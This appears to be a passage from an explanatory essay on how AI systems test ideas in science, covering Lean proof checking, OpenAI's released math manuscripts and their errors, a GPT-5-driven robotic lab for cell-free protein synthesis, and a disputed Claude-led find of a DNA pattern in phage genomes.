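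Infants differ greatly in how long they look at impossible events, according to *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events*. But on average they show an interest in these events long before anyone could have taught them about science. The wish to test things seems to start with a failed prediction.

That would also explain why adults do badly at Wason's task. An infant who sees a ball go through a wall is surprised without trying to be, but a student whose wrong guess keeps being confirmed has to look for a case that would contradict it. People probably have to learn to do this, and many don't apply the skill outside the subjects in which they learned it.

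A language model's prediction errors in pre-training change its weights, but they can't lead it to investigate what it got wrong, as the infants did with the ball. After training, a model can propose tests, as the puzzles show. Whether it does so seems to depend on its training and on what people ask of it, and there is little evidence of a drive like the infants'.

### What Lean accepts and refuses

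However many sets of numbers fit a rule, the next one might not. A mathematical proof removes this doubt because it covers every case at once, and a computer can check it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Here is the bat-and-ball puzzle in Lean, with the prices in cents:

```
theorem ball (b : Nat) (h : b + (b + 100) = 110) : b = 5 := by omega
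```

In this line, *b* is the price of the ball in cents, a whole number. The assumption is that a bat costs 100 cents more than the ball and that the two cost 110 cents together. The conclusion to be proved is that *b* is 5. The last word, "omega", calls a routine that looks for proofs about whole numbers. A small core program then checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic.

Lean accepts this line. If someone changes the 5 to 10, Lean rejects it, however confidently or well the author writes. It also rejects a step that has a wrong plus or minus sign, or that uses a theorem where its conditions don't hold. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will give a warning and carry on, so readers check whether any "sorry" remains.

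Checking a language model's proof with Lean is very different from having that model or a second one review it, because Lean doesn't rely on predictions of what usually comes next in a proof.

But Lean checks a proof only against the statement it receives. Suppose the person translating the puzzle misreads it and writes *b* + 100 = 110, which means the bat costs exactly $1.00. Lean will accept a proof that the ball costs 10 cents. The proof is valid, but it is for a different puzzle. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Even a familiar symbol like the minus sign can mislead, because 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

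Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what the author meant to prove. Lean can't do this, but it usually takes far less work than checking a long proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science. All ten came with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that none contained a "sorry". Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reported that people had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

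A much larger release, on 6 October, was checked much less thoroughly. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers.

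About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The remaining doubts about those results are mostly about whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. To check the other results, a reader has to follow the argument. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

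The errors appeared quickly. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so the mistake could survive only in an argument nobody had put into Lean. Reports differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says outside experts found it.

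Mathematicians have since given mixed verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. That is a problem even if the proof is correct, because mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere.

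It isn't clear who chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't reply when the magazine asked. OpenAI also kept its prompts private, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. If the model chose some of the questions, it did more of a mathematician's work than if it had only solved problems it was given. But it could also have chosen questions it was likely to be able to answer.

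OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to also release the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can check whether a particular proof is right, but they can't learn much about which kinds of problem the model fails on.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

A computer can check a proof on its own, but most of science needs measurements. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in which GPT-5 proposed experiments and received the results.

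The experiments concerned cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Researchers mix the parts of a cell that build proteins with DNA for the protein they want and the chemicals the process needs. The result depends on the amounts of many ingredients, so the best mixture is hard to calculate in advance.

GPT-5 designed mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots combined the liquids, kept them warm and measured how brightly they glowed. The test protein fluoresced green, so a brighter glow meant more protein. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next round. *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration* reports six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures in total, on 580 plates. The work took six months, according to R&D World.

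The cost of the ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein, about 40% below the previous best, which SynBioBeta gives as $698. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that each litre yielded 27% more protein. The higher yield alone would cut the cost per gram by about 21%, and a cheaper mixture would account for the rest.

People chose the goal, the protein and how to measure success, and they built the connection between GPT-5 and the laboratory. GPT-5 designed the individual tests. During the experiments, people mostly prepared the chemicals and supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines.

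This is a good example of a model testing ideas against something outside itself. If GPT-5 proposed a plausible mixture that didn't work, the mixture stayed dim, even if its ingredients were common in published recipes. In this respect, the laboratory experiments were a stricter test than having models judge their own word games.

The result is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 reasons. A laboratory that can try 36,000 mixtures would probably find improvements even if a much simpler program chose them, so measuring what GPT-5 added would require running such a program on the same robots. The measurements also tested whether a mixture worked, not whether GPT-5 was right about why, and a wrong explanation can still lead to a cheaper mixture. The project improved production of one standard protein, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations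 significant.

### A pattern beside an enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered what might be a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

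Repeating DNA is also a feature of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes, which is why the announcement attracted so much attention. Anthropic acknowledged that scientists already knew about the enzyme. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that the claimed discovery was the pattern beside it.

Here people chose the general subject but let Claude decide what was interesting, so it had more influence over the question than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. Anyone with the sequences can check whether the pattern is there, but finding out what it does takes laboratory experiments, and Anthropic's scientists have run some without finding the answer. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

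Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published the pattern, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, made a similar complaint against OpenAI that month, and OpenAI denied it.

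If Mestre's group did find the same pattern, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Claude is less likely to have been the first to find it. The dispute is about whether Claude worked the finding out from the DNA or had already learned it from the group's work. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trained on that work. But Anthropic holds the records that could show whether it did, so outsiders can't check its denial the way they can check a Lean proof.

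Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the pattern could be informative. If that model also found the pattern, it couldn't have learned it from the group's work. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be worse at the search.
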